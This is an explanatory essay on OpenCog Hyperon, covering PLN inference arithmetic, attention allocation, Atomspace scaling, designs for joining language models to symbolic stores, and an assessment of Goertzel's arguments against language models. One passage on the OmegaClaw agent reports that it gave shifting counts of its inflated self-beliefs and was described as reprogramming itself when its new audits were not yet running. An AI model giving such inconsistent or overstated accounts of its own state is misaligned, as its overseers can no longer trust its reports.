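The basic inference is deduction: from "A's are usually B's" and "B's are usually C's", work out how often A's are C's. As an example, take a library with 1,000 members. A is the students, B is the members under 25, and C is the members who borrow e-books. Suppose the store contains these strengths:

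- 10% of members are students (s_A = 0.1) and 10% are under 25 (s_B = 0.1).
- 30% of members borrow e-books (s_C = 0.3).
- 80% of students are under 25 (s_AB = 0.8).
- 90% of members under 25 borrow e-books (s_BC = 0.9).

The standard PLN formula for the share of students who borrow e-books is:

```
s_AC = s_AB × s_BC + (1 − s_AB) × (s_C − s_B × s_BC) / (1 − s_B)
     = 0.8 × 0.9   + 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.09) / 0.9
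     = 0.72        + 0.047
     = 0.77 (rounded)
```

The formula is easier to follow as a count of people. Of 100 students, 80 are under 25. If they borrow e-books at the same 90% rate as other young members, that makes 72 borrowers. The library has 300 e-book borrowers, of whom 90 are under 25, so the other 210 are among the 900 older members, a rate of about 23%. At that rate, about 5 of the 20 older students borrow e-books, for a total of about 77. When both rules hold without exception, s_AB and s_BC are 1, so the second part of the formula is zero and the answer is 1, as in ordinary logic.

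The phrase "at the same rate" states the independence assumption, which is that within an age group, being a student makes no difference to whether a member borrows e-books. This could easily be false, for example if students get their e-books from their university. The five numbers in the store are compatible with any answer from 0.70, if students avoid the library's e-books as far as the numbers allow, to 1.00, if every student borrows them. The result of 0.77 is a reasonable guess within that range, but it is less exact than it looks.

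Goertzel is open about this and describes the assumption as crude. He adds that other probabilistic methods, such as Bayesian networks, make assumptions that are similar or worse. He also gives an alternative formula, which assumes that each concept occupies a sphere in a space of features:

```
s_AC = s_AB × s_BC / min(1, s_AB + s_BC)
```

It gives 0.72 for the library without taking into account how common students or e-book borrowers are. PLN lets a developer choose either formula, or derive another if a more refined assumption is justified. This flexibility is sensible, but it makes the answer depend partly on the developer's choice.

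### What a wrong number does

Even with the right formula, the result can be no better than the strengths that go into it. This is what happens to the library example when one input is wrong and the others stay the same:

| The store has | Instead of | Share of students who borrow e-books |
|---|---|---|
| correct inputs | | 0.77 |
| 50% of under-25s borrow e-books | 90% | 0.46 |
| 40% of students are under 25 | 80% | 0.50 |
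| 60% of all members borrow e-books | 30% | 0.83 |

The first mistake matters most because nearly four fifths of the error in that strength passes into the conclusion. The last has little effect here because only 20% of students are 25 or older, but it would matter much more if few students were under 25.

Confidence values don't help to find mistaken inputs. When the strengths of single terms are very uncertain, Goertzel approximates the confidence of a conclusion by multiplying the confidences of its two premises. Two premises at 0.9 therefore give 0.81, whether they are right or wrong. If an editor mistakenly enters 50% with a confidence of 0.9, the resulting answer of 0.46 has a confidence of 0.81, the same as the correct answer would have had. To find the mistake, someone has to doubt the answer and trace it back through the stored inputs.

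The least reliable inputs are probably the strengths of single terms. Goertzel expects that, in most contexts, a system will have to infer most of them because it cannot observe them directly. They matter most in induction, where the store records how often B's are A's but PLN needs to know how often A's are B's. For example, the store might record that 80% of under-25s (B) are students (A), but not how many students are under 25. PLN then uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies 0.8 by s_B/s_A. If both terms have a strength of 10%, the result is 0.8 again and the conclusion is still 0.77. If someone has entered 20% for students, the result is 0.4 and the conclusion drops to 0.50. If someone has entered 5%, the result is 1.6, which is impossible for a probability, so the inconsistency in the inputs can at least be detected.

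The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) avoids this difficulty because it gives no probabilities to single terms. Pei Wang, who was on the Novamente team, developed it, and Goertzel designed PLN partly to capture its advantages within ordinary probability theory. Goertzel compared the two systems for cases where the strengths of terms are very uncertain. For deduction, when PLN assumes independence, both systems produce the same product of strength and confidence, although the individual values differ. The comparison uses approximations and small calculations, and it does not test either system's conclusions against facts. The agreement may also mean less than it seems, because Goertzel suspects that NARS relies on a hidden assumption similar to independence.

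### Choosing what to infer

These methods derive the conclusion that follows from a particular set of statements, but they do not select which statements to combine, which is the harder problem in a large store. If a program has ten plausible options at each step, there are 100 million different chains of eight steps. Some rules can also be applied forever. With the rule `(Implies (Human $x) (Human (mother-of $x)))`, a program can infer that Plato's mother was human, then his grandmother, and so on. No general test can determine in advance whether a search will end, so a search with no result after an hour might succeed in the next minute or never.

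OpenCog directs its programs' effort through attention allocation, which the team calls ECAN. Every Atom can carry a number for its short-term importance. Atoms above a threshold are in the attentional focus, the system's equivalent of working memory, where programs spend most of their effort. Importance spreads between Atoms inside and outside the focus. SingularityNET's *Distributed Atomspace (DAS)* describes an Attention Broker for the version of the Atomspace that runs across several machines. The Attention Broker keeps separate importance values for different contexts and adjusts them according to users' queries, using Hebbian networks, in which items that are active together become more strongly connected. The search software then returns the most important results first, and the program that creates new links can stop after a fixed number of them.

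If attention reduces ten options per step to three, the 100 million eight-step chains become 6,561. But the right chain survives only if the filter keeps the right option at every step. If each step has a 90% chance of keeping it, the whole chain survives about 43% of the time. A filter that learns from past queries may also be worst at finding connections nobody has asked about, the ones that would matter most in a scientific application. Published figures on how often attention allocation discards something useful are hard to find.

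The team expects attention to need help from other processes in solving this problem. Goertzel (2018), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, proposes that a general intelligence needs several kinds of learning and reasoning, each suited to a different kind of memory, and that they must help one another when one gets stuck. For example, a long inference might run into too many options, and attention allocation can remove the unimportant ones. Another process can shorten the chain by creating a new concept, such as "under 25" in a store that had recorded only birth dates. A third can look for patterns in the data about the concepts where the inference stopped. A process that gets stuck has to translate its unfinished work into a form that another process can use. The team wants all the processes to run in the same large Atomspace because it expects sharing one store to produce this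 kind of cooperation.

Cognitive synergy is a design idea with little evidence behind it so far. Goertzel's 2018 paper defines it mathematically: two processes have synergy when getting past an obstacle together takes less effort than doing so separately. That makes the idea testable in principle. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, a 2026 post about AI agents that help to improve their own design, Goertzel admitted that the parts of Hyperon's architecture "might fail to synergize" and that the team did not yet have the tests to find out. He proposes running a system with every combination of the new parts switched on or off. With three parts, there are eight versions, and there is synergy if the version with all three does better than the separate gains would predict. This is a good experiment, and it is a little surprising that a project built around synergy since its early years had not already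 run it.

### The cost of matching

Unification takes a lot of computation, even before the system chooses what to infer. An ordinary database finds entries about Plato by looking up his name in an index. In an Atomspace, a stored entry such as `(Mortal $y)` also applies to Plato without containing his name, so a search has to check entries with variables too. Vandervorst calls unification "a heavy hammer" that many tasks do not need.

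Queries that depend on one another add to the computation. Suppose a programmer writes the Plato search as two queries, one inside the other. Unless the software does extra compilation first, Vandervorst explains, it runs the second query once for every result of the first. In a store with 10,000 rules and ten facts, a program makes 10,000 further queries if it starts from the rules, but only ten if it starts from the facts. Database designers have long worked on choosing the better order, but he notes that unification complicates this.

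Some evidence suggests that unification need not be slow in practice. *Subgraph Isomorphism* (2025) compares two Prolog programs that look for a complex pattern in a graph with programs in more conventional languages. It reports that the Prolog versions were far shorter and about as fast, although they did not spread the work over several processors as the others did. A spike in the results at 2 to 4 million edges remains unexplained, and a graph of that size is small for a general knowledge base. Some of Hyperon's developers have followed this approach with TrueAGI's *PeTTa*, an implementation of MeTTa written in Prolog.

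### How large an Atomspace can get

Potapov lists two main challenges for Hyperon. One is scaling metagraphs to at least the amount of information that language models absorb. The other is the brittleness of symbolic methods, which often depend on hand-written rules.

An Atomspace too large for one machine has to be divided among several, and the hard part is deciding where to divide it. Vepstas (2020), in *Distributed Atomspace*, reported that two versions he had recently built worked but did not scale. He blamed the difficulty of knowing which Atoms are "near" each other and should be moved together. If a search has to fetch every link from another machine, it spends most of its time waiting for the network.

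Andre Senna, who led the design of Hyperon's Distributed Atomspace, met a similar problem. Databases usually run faster by keeping recently used data, or data from nearby locations, in fast memory. Senna found that these policies performed badly because neither recent use nor location predicts which Atoms a program will need next. His solution puts a small Atomspace on the user's machine, and programs supply patterns that determine which Atoms to fetch from the main store. The main store uses two ordinary databases, Redis for the connections between Atoms and MongoDB for their names and properties, because neither has all the types of index that the searches require.

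By October 2023 the team had tested a prototype with 300 million Atoms on five servers, three of which ran Redis. Senna described the response times as "encouraging" but gave no figures. The prototype was then separate from the MeTTa interpreter, so the test does not show how fast a MeTTa program could reason over a store of this size.

The prototype's 300 million Atoms on five machines are a modest number compared with ordinary knowledge graphs, and they hold fewer than 300 million facts because an Atomspace counts names as well as statements. In *sparqloscope dblp benchmark results*, Fluree tested seven triple stores, including its own, with about 561.5 million triples on a single machine with 16 processor cores. Only two of the stores answered all 105 queries. Triple stores also do less than an Atomspace, since they don't look for variables in the stored data.

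MORK is a newer engine meant to make Hyperon run much faster on a single machine. Its main data structure is a trie, a tree in which entries with the same beginning share a branch. `(Human Plato)` and `(Human Socrates)` share a branch up to "Human" and divide only at the names, so a search for `(Human $x)` goes to that branch and reads everything below it. The engine can also combine or compare whole stores by working on their shared branches instead of going through the entries one at a time. The project page, *A blazing fast hypergraph processing kernel for Hyperon*, gives the goal as loading and searching more than a billion Atoms on one powerful workstation, with some important tasks expected to run thousands to millions of times faster. The page reports no results to compare with these targets.

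The more recent figures come from an interview with Igor Malovytsia, a SingularityNET engineer who works on MORK, in MEXC's *Tasks that once would have taken millions of years can become feasible* (2025). The interviewer credits his work with raising the data volume from 100 gigabytes to 4 terabytes and cutting memory use by a factor of a hundred, mainly by keeping the trie on disk in a compact form. Malovytsia says that rewriting the critical code in Rust made it about six times faster, and that MORK is at least three times faster than its competitors, but he does not name the competitors or the tasks. A sixfold gain is plausible for such a rewrite, but nobody can check the comparison with competitors without a published test like Fluree's, which includes the data and queries needed to repeat it. MORK's developers list running across several machines only as a possible later feature, so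 a store that outgrows one machine's disk still needs the Distributed Atomspace.

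## How would OpenCog connect a language model to an Atomspace?

OpenCog can reason only over what is in its Atomspace, and Goertzel has always wanted to avoid writing that content by hand. A language model could write it instead, since it can already process ordinary sentences. The OpenCog team has proposed three ways to connect the two. In the loosest, the model and the Atomspace exchange sentences. In a closer one, programs search the model as if it were a knowledge store, and may also read the numbers inside it. In the closest, the model's neural network is held in the Atomspace's memory. So far, only the first method has led to an agent that the public can talk to.

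### One sentence through the translation loop

Suppose a user types "Most swans in this park are white" and later asks whether Bella, one of the swans, is white. The model first has to turn the sentence into MeTTa. TrueAGI's *PLN wiki* (2026) gives a format for statements that PLN can use, in which each statement has a strength and a confidence (marked `stv`) and an evidence number. With a second statement about Bella, the result might be:

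```
(Sentence ((Inheritance ParkSwan White) (stv 0.8 0.7)) (1))
(Sentence ((Inheritance Bella ParkSwan) (stv 1.0 0.9)) (2))
```

`Inheritance` means that things of the first kind are also things of the second kind, as often as the strength indicates.

Meaning can get lost at several points in this step. The speaker gave no number, and "most" could mean 55% or 95%, so the 0.8 is the model's guess. The confidence of 0.7 is also a guess, about how well the speaker knows the park. The model also has to keep the words "in this park". If it writes `Swan` instead of `ParkSwan`, the store has a rule about swans everywhere, and a program will conclude that a swan in Perth, where the native swans are black, is probably white. If it writes `ParkSwan`, it also has to add a statement that a `ParkSwan` is a `Swan`, or nothing the store holds about swans will apply to Bella.

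*NL2Logic* (2026), which covers translation into first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), finds that earlier methods based on language models don't follow the formal grammar reliably and are weak at capturing the meaning of individual clauses. The second fault is worse, because a missing bracket usually causes an error that someone will notice, while a dropped clause leaves a valid statement with a different meaning. In the paper's method, the model breaks the sentence down piece by piece into a tree, and an ordinary program writes the code from that tree. This should prevent grammar errors, but the model still has to understand the clauses. OpenCog has the further difficulty of choosing a strength for words like "most", which first-order logic does not have.

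Inference is the easy step. A program calls `PLN.Query` with the two statements, the term to evaluate, `(Inheritance Bella White)`, and a limit on the number of steps. Since Bella is certainly one of the park's swans, the second half of the deduction formula is zero and the strength is 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8. Multiplying the confidences, as in Goertzel's approximation, gives 0.63. PLN also returns the evidence numbers, 1 and 2, so anyone can trace the answer to two particular sentences. The calculation ignores anything the store doesn't contain. If Bella is a cygnet, for example, she is probably grey, but the formula still treats her as a typical swan of the park.

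Finally, the model turns the result into a sentence such as "Bella is probably white". "Probably" reflects the strength but not the confidence, so a strength of 0.8 sounds the same whether it is based on a thousand sightings or a passing remark. The model may also add a claim from its own weights, for example that Bella is a mute swan, and the user cannot tell that it did not come from the Atomspace. Developers could reduce both problems by showing the numbers and the source sentences beside the answer.

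### Feeding the conclusions back

*Generative AI vs. AGI* extends this loop. Software would translate the model's text into logic, let OpenCog reason over it, translate the conclusions back into ordinary language and add them to the text used to retrain the model. The cycle would then repeat. The reasoning would include deduction, induction (these twenty swans in the park are white, so most of the park's swans probably are) and abduction (Bella is white, so she may be one of the park's swans). OpenCog might also invent concepts by blending existing ones. Goertzel's premise is that language models are good at surface patterns, and that other parts of the system should do most of the abstract thinking.

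Retraining could teach a model consequences that nobody has written down, including the reversed facts that models often miss. It could also make guesses look like knowledge. Suppose "Bella is probably white" goes into the training text and the model later repeats it. If the software gives the repeated sentence a new evidence number, PLN will treat it as independent evidence. In PLN the amount of evidence behind a confidence c is proportional to c/(1 − c), so doubling the evidence raises a confidence of 0.63 to 0.77, although nobody has looked at Bella again. TrueAGI recommends giving the same number to statements known to depend on each other. But a sentence that has passed through a model's weights no longer has its number attached, and it is hard to see how the software would recover it.

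Much of the code for a single pass exists, but the retraining cycle is still a proposal. Hyperon's *About MeTTaMotto* describes a library that lets MeTTa programs compose prompts and chain calls to language models, and its *About Semantic Parsing* describes a project that uses language models to translate sentences into logical forms. PLN runs as a MeTTa library.

### A language model that programs can search

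The second design hides the translation from the programmer. In Hyperon, any store that accepts the same basic commands counts as a Space, and a program can search them all in the same way. *OpenCog Hyperon* proposes wrapping a neural network so that it becomes one more Space, a "neural lobe" of the whole system. There could be several lobes for different purposes, connected to one another directly or through the main Atomspace. With a language model wrapped in this way, a programmer might write:

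```
! (match &language-model (Capital Australia $city) $city)
```

The wrapper would turn the pattern into the question "What is the capital of Australia?", send it to the model, and convert the reply into the symbol `Canberra`. The same line would search the ordinary Atomspace if `&self` replaced `&language-model`.

An Atomspace and a language model behave differently as Spaces. Given the pattern `(Swan $x)`, an Atomspace returns every swan it holds, while a model returns as many as it writes before it stops. If there is no answer, a model may invent one, whereas an Atomspace returns nothing. A model's reply also has no PLN strength, so the wrapper has to assign one. `add-atom` has no simple counterpart for a model, because adding a fact to a network means changing its weights. A programmer who treats all Spaces alike will eventually store a model's guess as a fact. As a precaution, the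 programmer can label every Atom that came from a model, so that later inferences can give it less confidence.

The wrapper could also work with activations instead of words. *Generative AI vs. AGI* gives a toy example with the board game Othello. The Atomspace would have Atoms for the squares of the board and others for the combinations of activations in a network that correspond to those squares. Links would connect the two sets. A program could then read what is on a square directly from the network, which would avoid all the loss of meaning that came from translating the swan sentence.

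Goertzel says the connection depends on researchers being able to find, with reasonable effort, a mathematical function of the neurons that identifies the network's representation of "cat", or of a relation such as "communicate". Othello is a favourable case because the board has only 64 squares, each empty, black or white. A program can also check every link against the real position, but there is no comparable answer key for "cat".

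Connecting the software is no longer the obstacle it was for OpenCog Classic. Hammer, in *MeTTa language transpiler*, reports that PeTTa works with PyTorch (a successor to Torch), OpenAI's models, vector databases and MORK, and that the company Life-like AI uses it for mobile robots, among other things. These connections let a program call a network and use its output. Goertzel's 2026 newsletter post, *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, lists links to a network's activations among the things the team has not yet built. The plan is to leave an existing language model unchanged and train additional layers that connect its activations to structures in the Atomspace. This will probably require models with public weights, because commercial APIs generally return text but not activations.

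### Putting the network into the Atomspace

SingularityNET's 2025 whitepaper calls wrapping a network "outside" integration and adds an "inside" mode. According to Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes*, a component called QuantiMORK would store the network's tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up its weights and activations, in the same trie that MORK uses for Atoms. MEXC adds that the format is "multiresolution". Such formats usually keep a rough summary of a block of numbers with finer corrections below it, so a program can read the summary first and the corrections only where it needs them. A trie suits this well because the summary can sit near the root and the corrections further along the branches.

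Symbolic and neural processes would then work on one memory, without copying data between them. An inference rule could examine the network's activations while the network was producing its answer about Bella, and a stored fact could alter them. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, has about eight billion weights, and MORK's goal is to handle more than a billion Atoms on one workstation. With one Atom for each weight, the model would exceed that goal several times over. QuantiMORK therefore has to pack many numbers into each entry, and the more it packs, the less a pattern search can do with any one of them. Sharing a memory also doesn't make the network easier to understand, since a weight stored as `(Weight 12 40 7)` with the value 0.31 is as obscure as the same weight in PyTorch.

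The inside mode would also train the network by predictive coding instead of the usual method, backpropagation. In backpropagation, the software runs an example through the network, measures the error at the output, and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed, so each layer has to wait for the layers after it. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next one, and each weight changes according to the prediction error next to it.

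A small example network has one input, one hidden unit and one output, joined by two weights that both start at 1. Each unit multiplies its input by the weight. The input is 1 and the correct output is 3.

1. The network predicts 1 for the hidden unit and 1 for the output.
2. The software fixes the input at 1 and the output at the correct value of 3. Only the hidden unit is free to change.
3. The hidden unit moves until the errors on its two sides balance. At its starting value of 1, it matches the prediction from the input exactly, but its own prediction for the output is wrong by 2. At 2, both errors are 1, and it settles there. This is the value of h that minimises (h − 1)² + (3 − h)².
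4. Each weight changes by the learning rate, times the error next to it, times the value that entered it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 1 × 1 to 1.1 and the second by 0.1 × 1 × 2 to 1.2.

For the same input the network now gives 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32 instead of 1, which is closer to 3. Each weight changed using only information from nearby parts of the network. This is attractive for a shared store, because many processes could update different regions at once and the network could keep learning while in use. The drawback is the third step, in which the network has to settle, usually over many small adjustments, for every example it learns from. Backpropagation needs only one pass forwards and one back. It also produced today's large language models, and predictive coding has no comparable record at that size.

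Goertzel (2025), in *ActPC-Geom*, proposes ways to speed up active predictive coding, a version of the method for systems that also choose actions. One is to replace KL divergence, the usual measure of the network's errors, with the Wasserstein distance. KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities one outcome at a time, so if the truth is "white", the score is the same whether the network favoured "grey" or "Thursday". The Wasserstein distance also takes account of how far apart the outcomes are, so "grey" counts as a smaller mistake. It takes much more computation, and Goertzel suggests training further networks to approximate the most computationally intensive parts. He would also let a population of symbolic rewriting rules learn from prediction errors, so that the rules and the network could improve together. He calls the approach "speculative" and his discussion of whether weights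 could change fast enough in real time "A Very Preliminary Analysis".

Evidence that QuantiMORK works is lacking. Neither summary of the whitepaper gives measurements. The developers' Hyperon forum has sections for fourteen parts of the project, including MORK, PLN and semantic parsing, but none for QuantiMORK. The missing section is a weak sign, but it fits Goertzel's description of predictive coding as something still to be added.

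### What decides when to ask the model

A system with a language model, PLN and several other processes needs some way of choosing among them. In the whitepaper, PRIMUS does this with two loops that run over the same Atomspace. In the goal-directed loop, a component called MetaMo supplies the motives, another called SubRep divides large tasks into smaller ones, and ECAN allocates attention. The ambient loop runs in the background, looking for patterns and storing knowledge more compactly. For instance, it might find that all the grey swans in the store had hatched that year, and create a concept for them. The next time the question about Bella came up, the goal-directed loop could check her age first.

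PRIMUS also has a common measure of how hard a piece of reasoning is, called "geodesic effort". In principle, the system could use it to compare the effort of a longer inference with that of asking the language model, although an answer that takes little effort may be wrong. The summaries mention pilot projects in games, social robotics, biology and mathematics, but again give no results. The components are designed to work together, but the team has yet to test whether this synergy occurs in practice.

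### OmegaClaw, the version that runs

In 2026 the team produced OmegaClaw, which Goertzel describes as the first thing from Hyperon that an ordinary person can chat with. It follows the design of OpenClaw, a program that runs a language model in a continuous loop and lets it use a computer. OmegaClaw's central program is about 200 lines of MeTTa, according to ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw Core*, and runs on PeTTa. By default OmegaClaw uses Anthropic's Claude over the internet, but users can choose other language models. A public version called Oma is available on Telegram.

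*Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw* lists working memory, long-term memory and the Atomspace as three kinds of memory. OmegaClaw also uses embeddings for memory, as ordinary retrieval systems do. The agent has two reasoning engines, PLN and the logic of NARS. OmegaClaw is therefore a form of the translation design in which the language model directs the use of these engines.

This is close to the reverse of what the team recommended in 2023. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Potapov argued that connecting existing language models to a knowledge graph and a reasoning system, especially through prompts, was probably not enough for human-level intelligence. He preferred to treat networks as reflexes or skills controlled by explicit knowledge. *Generative AI vs. AGI* puts hybrids coordinated by a language model in the same class as ChatGPT, and argues that this class is not a practical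 route to human-level intelligence. OmegaClaw belongs to the class by that definition. Goertzel seems aware of the problem, since he writes that the team is moving control step by step from the language model to the Atomspace. A related design called Qwestor is nearer to the original idea. According to a summary by a reader of Goertzel's newsletter, its language model would mainly translate, and Hyperon would do the logical reasoning.

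The most detailed published result is a conversation in which Goertzel gave an OmegaClaw agent named Max Botnick a mathematical paper on honesty in intelligent agents, which he had written with the help of several language models. The agent objected that the main theorem assumed an agent could detect its own inconsistencies. It cited an earlier audit in which it had recorded seven beliefs about itself and failed to notice that some were inflated until a colleague of Goertzel's challenged them. Goertzel accepted the objection and added a theorem about scheduled audits, which make the agent compare its beliefs across contexts whether or not it has noticed an inconsistency. The agent then matched the new terms to parts of its own software.

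The objection is a good one, but the agent's account of the audit changed during the conversation. It first wrote that five of the seven beliefs were inflated and that the colleague's challenge had exposed them. Later it wrote that the colleague had caught two of the seven, and used that figure to estimate a quantity in the theorem. Goertzel presents the estimate as an example of the agent tying mathematics to its own experience, and does not comment on the discrepancy. A symbolic memory is meant partly to catch such contradictions. The post's subtitle also describes the agent as reprogramming itself, but in its last message on the subject the agent wrote that the new audits were built but not yet running in its main loop.

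Goertzel says the agent is nowhere near human level and has only a thin symbolic layer, but he finds "noticeably more sense of a there there" than in an ordinary chatbot or a similar agent without Hyperon. This is an impression, and his post does not include a comparison with the same language model working without the Atomspace. Such a comparison should give the plain model an equally long memory in text files, since much of the agent's apparent character may come from remembering earlier conversations. The reader who summarised Qwestor had built an agent with such memory files on Anthropic's Claude Code and found them useful for projects lasting several days.

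After the AGI-26 conference in San Francisco, Goertzel and his colleagues began designing the tests that the team had lacked. These involve mazes, simulated robots, software repair and mathematical proofs, with simpler specialist programs as baselines. Goertzel does not accept "one impressive demonstration" as sufficient evidence of progress, so the conversation about honesty would not be enough.

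One of the planned methods would suit the translation loop well. Testers replace one component of an agent with another that supplies the right answer, to find out which part is weak. For the swan sentence, a person would write the Atoms by hand and leave everything else unchanged. If the agent's answers improved, the model's translation was at fault, and if they stayed the same, the problem was in the reasoning or the wording of the reply. The test needs no new software, only a few hundred sentences and someone to write the MeTTa.

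## Is there a good argument for moving concepts out of the network?

Joining a language model to an Atomspace would take years of work, and it is worth doing only if some knowledge is better off outside the network. Goertzel has not published his case as one formal argument, but most of it is in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, his long critique of language models from September 2023. It runs roughly as follows:

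1. Training a network to predict text does not teach it to separate what is true from what is merely plausible.
2. Such a network cannot reason reliably over many steps or go far beyond its training data.
3. People can inspect and correct explicit statements, and programs can keep them consistent.
4. A metagraph can hold what the network knows without losing what matters.
5. A network and a store together can do more than either alone.

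Goertzel concludes that developers should connect the network's concepts to an explicit store and do most of the abstract reasoning there. This conclusion depends most on the fourth claim, that a metagraph can hold the network's knowledge. People might want a readable copy of that knowledge even if language models had no faults. But if a metagraph can't hold it, the models' faults are a reason to look for a different remedy.

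### Telling the true from the plausible

Goertzel traces hallucination to the training objective, which is to continue a text in the most probable way. If the right answer doesn't appear often in the training data, a false answer that resembles the data may be more probable than any true one. He quotes a user who asked ChatGPT for references on the mathematics of lists and received five made-up ones, with links. In his own tests for a music search engine, he asked GPT-4 for something halfway between the country singer Garth Brooks and the atonal composer Arnold Schoenberg, suitable for cleaning out a basement. It invented a plausible title and artist, "The Twelve-Tone Two-Step" by Garth Schoenberg and the Basement Boys.

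The proof by Kalai and colleagues that models must get some rarely mentioned facts wrong supports Goertzel, at least for the first stage of training. But a network may also hold information about how reliable an answer is, even if the answer doesn't show it. Goertzel made this point two months after his critique, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Ben Goertzel on Generative AI vs. AGI*, and predicted that developers could get rid of nearly all hallucinations without a big change to the architecture. One method is to attach a probe, a small program that detects the pattern in the model's activations when it is hallucinating. Another is to ask the same question in many different wordings. A model will give the same date for Adam Kalai's birthday each time if it has learned the date, but will probably give several if it hasn't. Rewording the question misses errors that the model has learned thoroughly,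 such as popular misconceptions, because those answers are consistent too.

Goertzel thinks that such filters would be very useful in products but would not bring general intelligence any closer. People make things up all the time, he says, but they can usually tell their inventions from their memories because they understand their own minds. In his 2023 critique, he wants comparing hypotheses with reality to be a basic part of the architecture, and he accepts that a knowledge graph is a weak substitute for reality unless the system has shaped the graph through its own experience of acting in the world. This is a serious problem for the translation loop, in which a language model fills the Atomspace from text, because the Atoms would have no better contact with the world than the model that wrote them.

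Three years later, some models reliably decline questions they can't answer, but chatbots still have trouble with facts that change. McQue (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, as were about a third of Claude's. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit behind the test says it got comparable results on the web.

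An outdated answer is a different fault from an invented one. If a polling place moved in September, the old address was correct when the model's training text was written, so being better at telling true statements from false ones would not help. The model has to look up the current address. It could use a knowledge graph, if someone keeps it up to date, but a current web page in the prompt would work just as well. Goertzel is right that predicting text does not by itself separate true statements from plausible ones. This is a good reason to check a model's answers against an outside source, but it doesn't show that the source should be symbolic, let alone that its symbols should be extracted from the model.

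### Reasoning over many steps

The claim about reasoning has held up much worse. Goertzel argued that if each step in a chain of reasoning has a decent chance of being wrong, a long chain almost certainly contains an error, and everything after the error is useless. In one of his examples, a user asked GPT-4 to multiply 598,384,893,993 by 9,499,944, and it answered 5,683,836,626,346,792. The correct product is about 5.68 × 10¹⁸, so GPT-4 had the first three digits right but was a thousand times too low. It then listed prime factors for its answer and wrongly stated that they multiply back to it. On SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, no system at the time scored above 36%. Goertzel found it intuitively clear that no variation on the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, would reach the level of PhD research.

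Some of his evidence was out of date before he published it. In June 2023 the logician Selmer Bringsjord reported that GPT-4 could not find an integer n such that, if n is prime, every positive integer is prime. Any number that isn't prime works, such as 4, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. By September, GPT-4 with a tool for running code gave the right answer.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found by working with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). By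 then, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

Goertzel's arithmetic was still right. If each of the 17 million lines had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance of an error-free proof would be about one in 24 million. But his argument fails because a system can find a bad step and repair it before going on, especially when a program reports which step is bad. His own paper contains an early example. When researchers prompted GPT-4 to write a program that verified each answer, its score on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 54% to 84%.

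Lean is a symbolic system, so the proof is a success for hybrids, but this doesn't rescue Goertzel's claim, because the systems he criticised include hybrids in which a language model coordinates the other tools. A better defence is that a person did much of the coordinating. Goertzel argued in 2023 that the general intelligence in an AI application comes largely from the human who works out how to fit the pieces together. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge's proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. But the same report says that most of the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, so expert guidance can't explain them.

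### Going beyond the data

Goertzel also called language models "closed-scope" systems. He argued that they can handle an enormous range of tasks, but that the range is fixed and consists of tasks people have illustrated on the internet. His colleague Potapov gave the example of a spaceship using a planet's gravity to change course. An image model that had never seen a picture of this could draw a spaceship and a planet, but it could not work out the manoeuvre from an understanding of ships and gravity.

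The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) has more recent evidence, from an organisation that Goertzel heads. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither gave a definition. The society therefore compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence over the years. These are some of the scores it collected:

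| Test | What it involves | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | very difficult mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | unfamiliar environments without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | tasks at a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | expert-level academic questions | 57.2% |

The scores aren't comparable, since a lower one may only mean a harder test. ARC-AGI-3 bears most directly on Goertzel's claim. An agent has to explore an environment, work out the goal and plan how to reach it, all without verbal instructions. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. This result makes it hard to call the system closed-scope, because the test was designed to be unfamiliar.

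Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. This partly supports Goertzel, who had linked models' trouble with long reasoning to the poor connection between their working memory and their long-term memory. But the improvement came from keeping a record of the model's own reasoning, without a metagraph. He had also cited a similar result, in which researchers gave a language model an external memory and showed that it could then imitate any computer program without any change to its weights.

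The AGI Society rightly does not conclude that Astra is generally intelligent. It points out that there is no generally accepted test and that nobody has run some of the proposed ones on Astra. It also notes that OpenAI credits a different, more capable model with its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 also warn that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. Goertzel's narrower claim, that models of this kind would stay close to their data, is still in doubt.

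The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus remains a critic of language models. His *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* returns to a 2025 Apple study that tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Models solved it with few disks but failed with many. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 disks need 127 moves and 20 disks need more than a million. Few people could write out a million moves without a mistake either, but a program of about ten lines can, and a current model can write that program.

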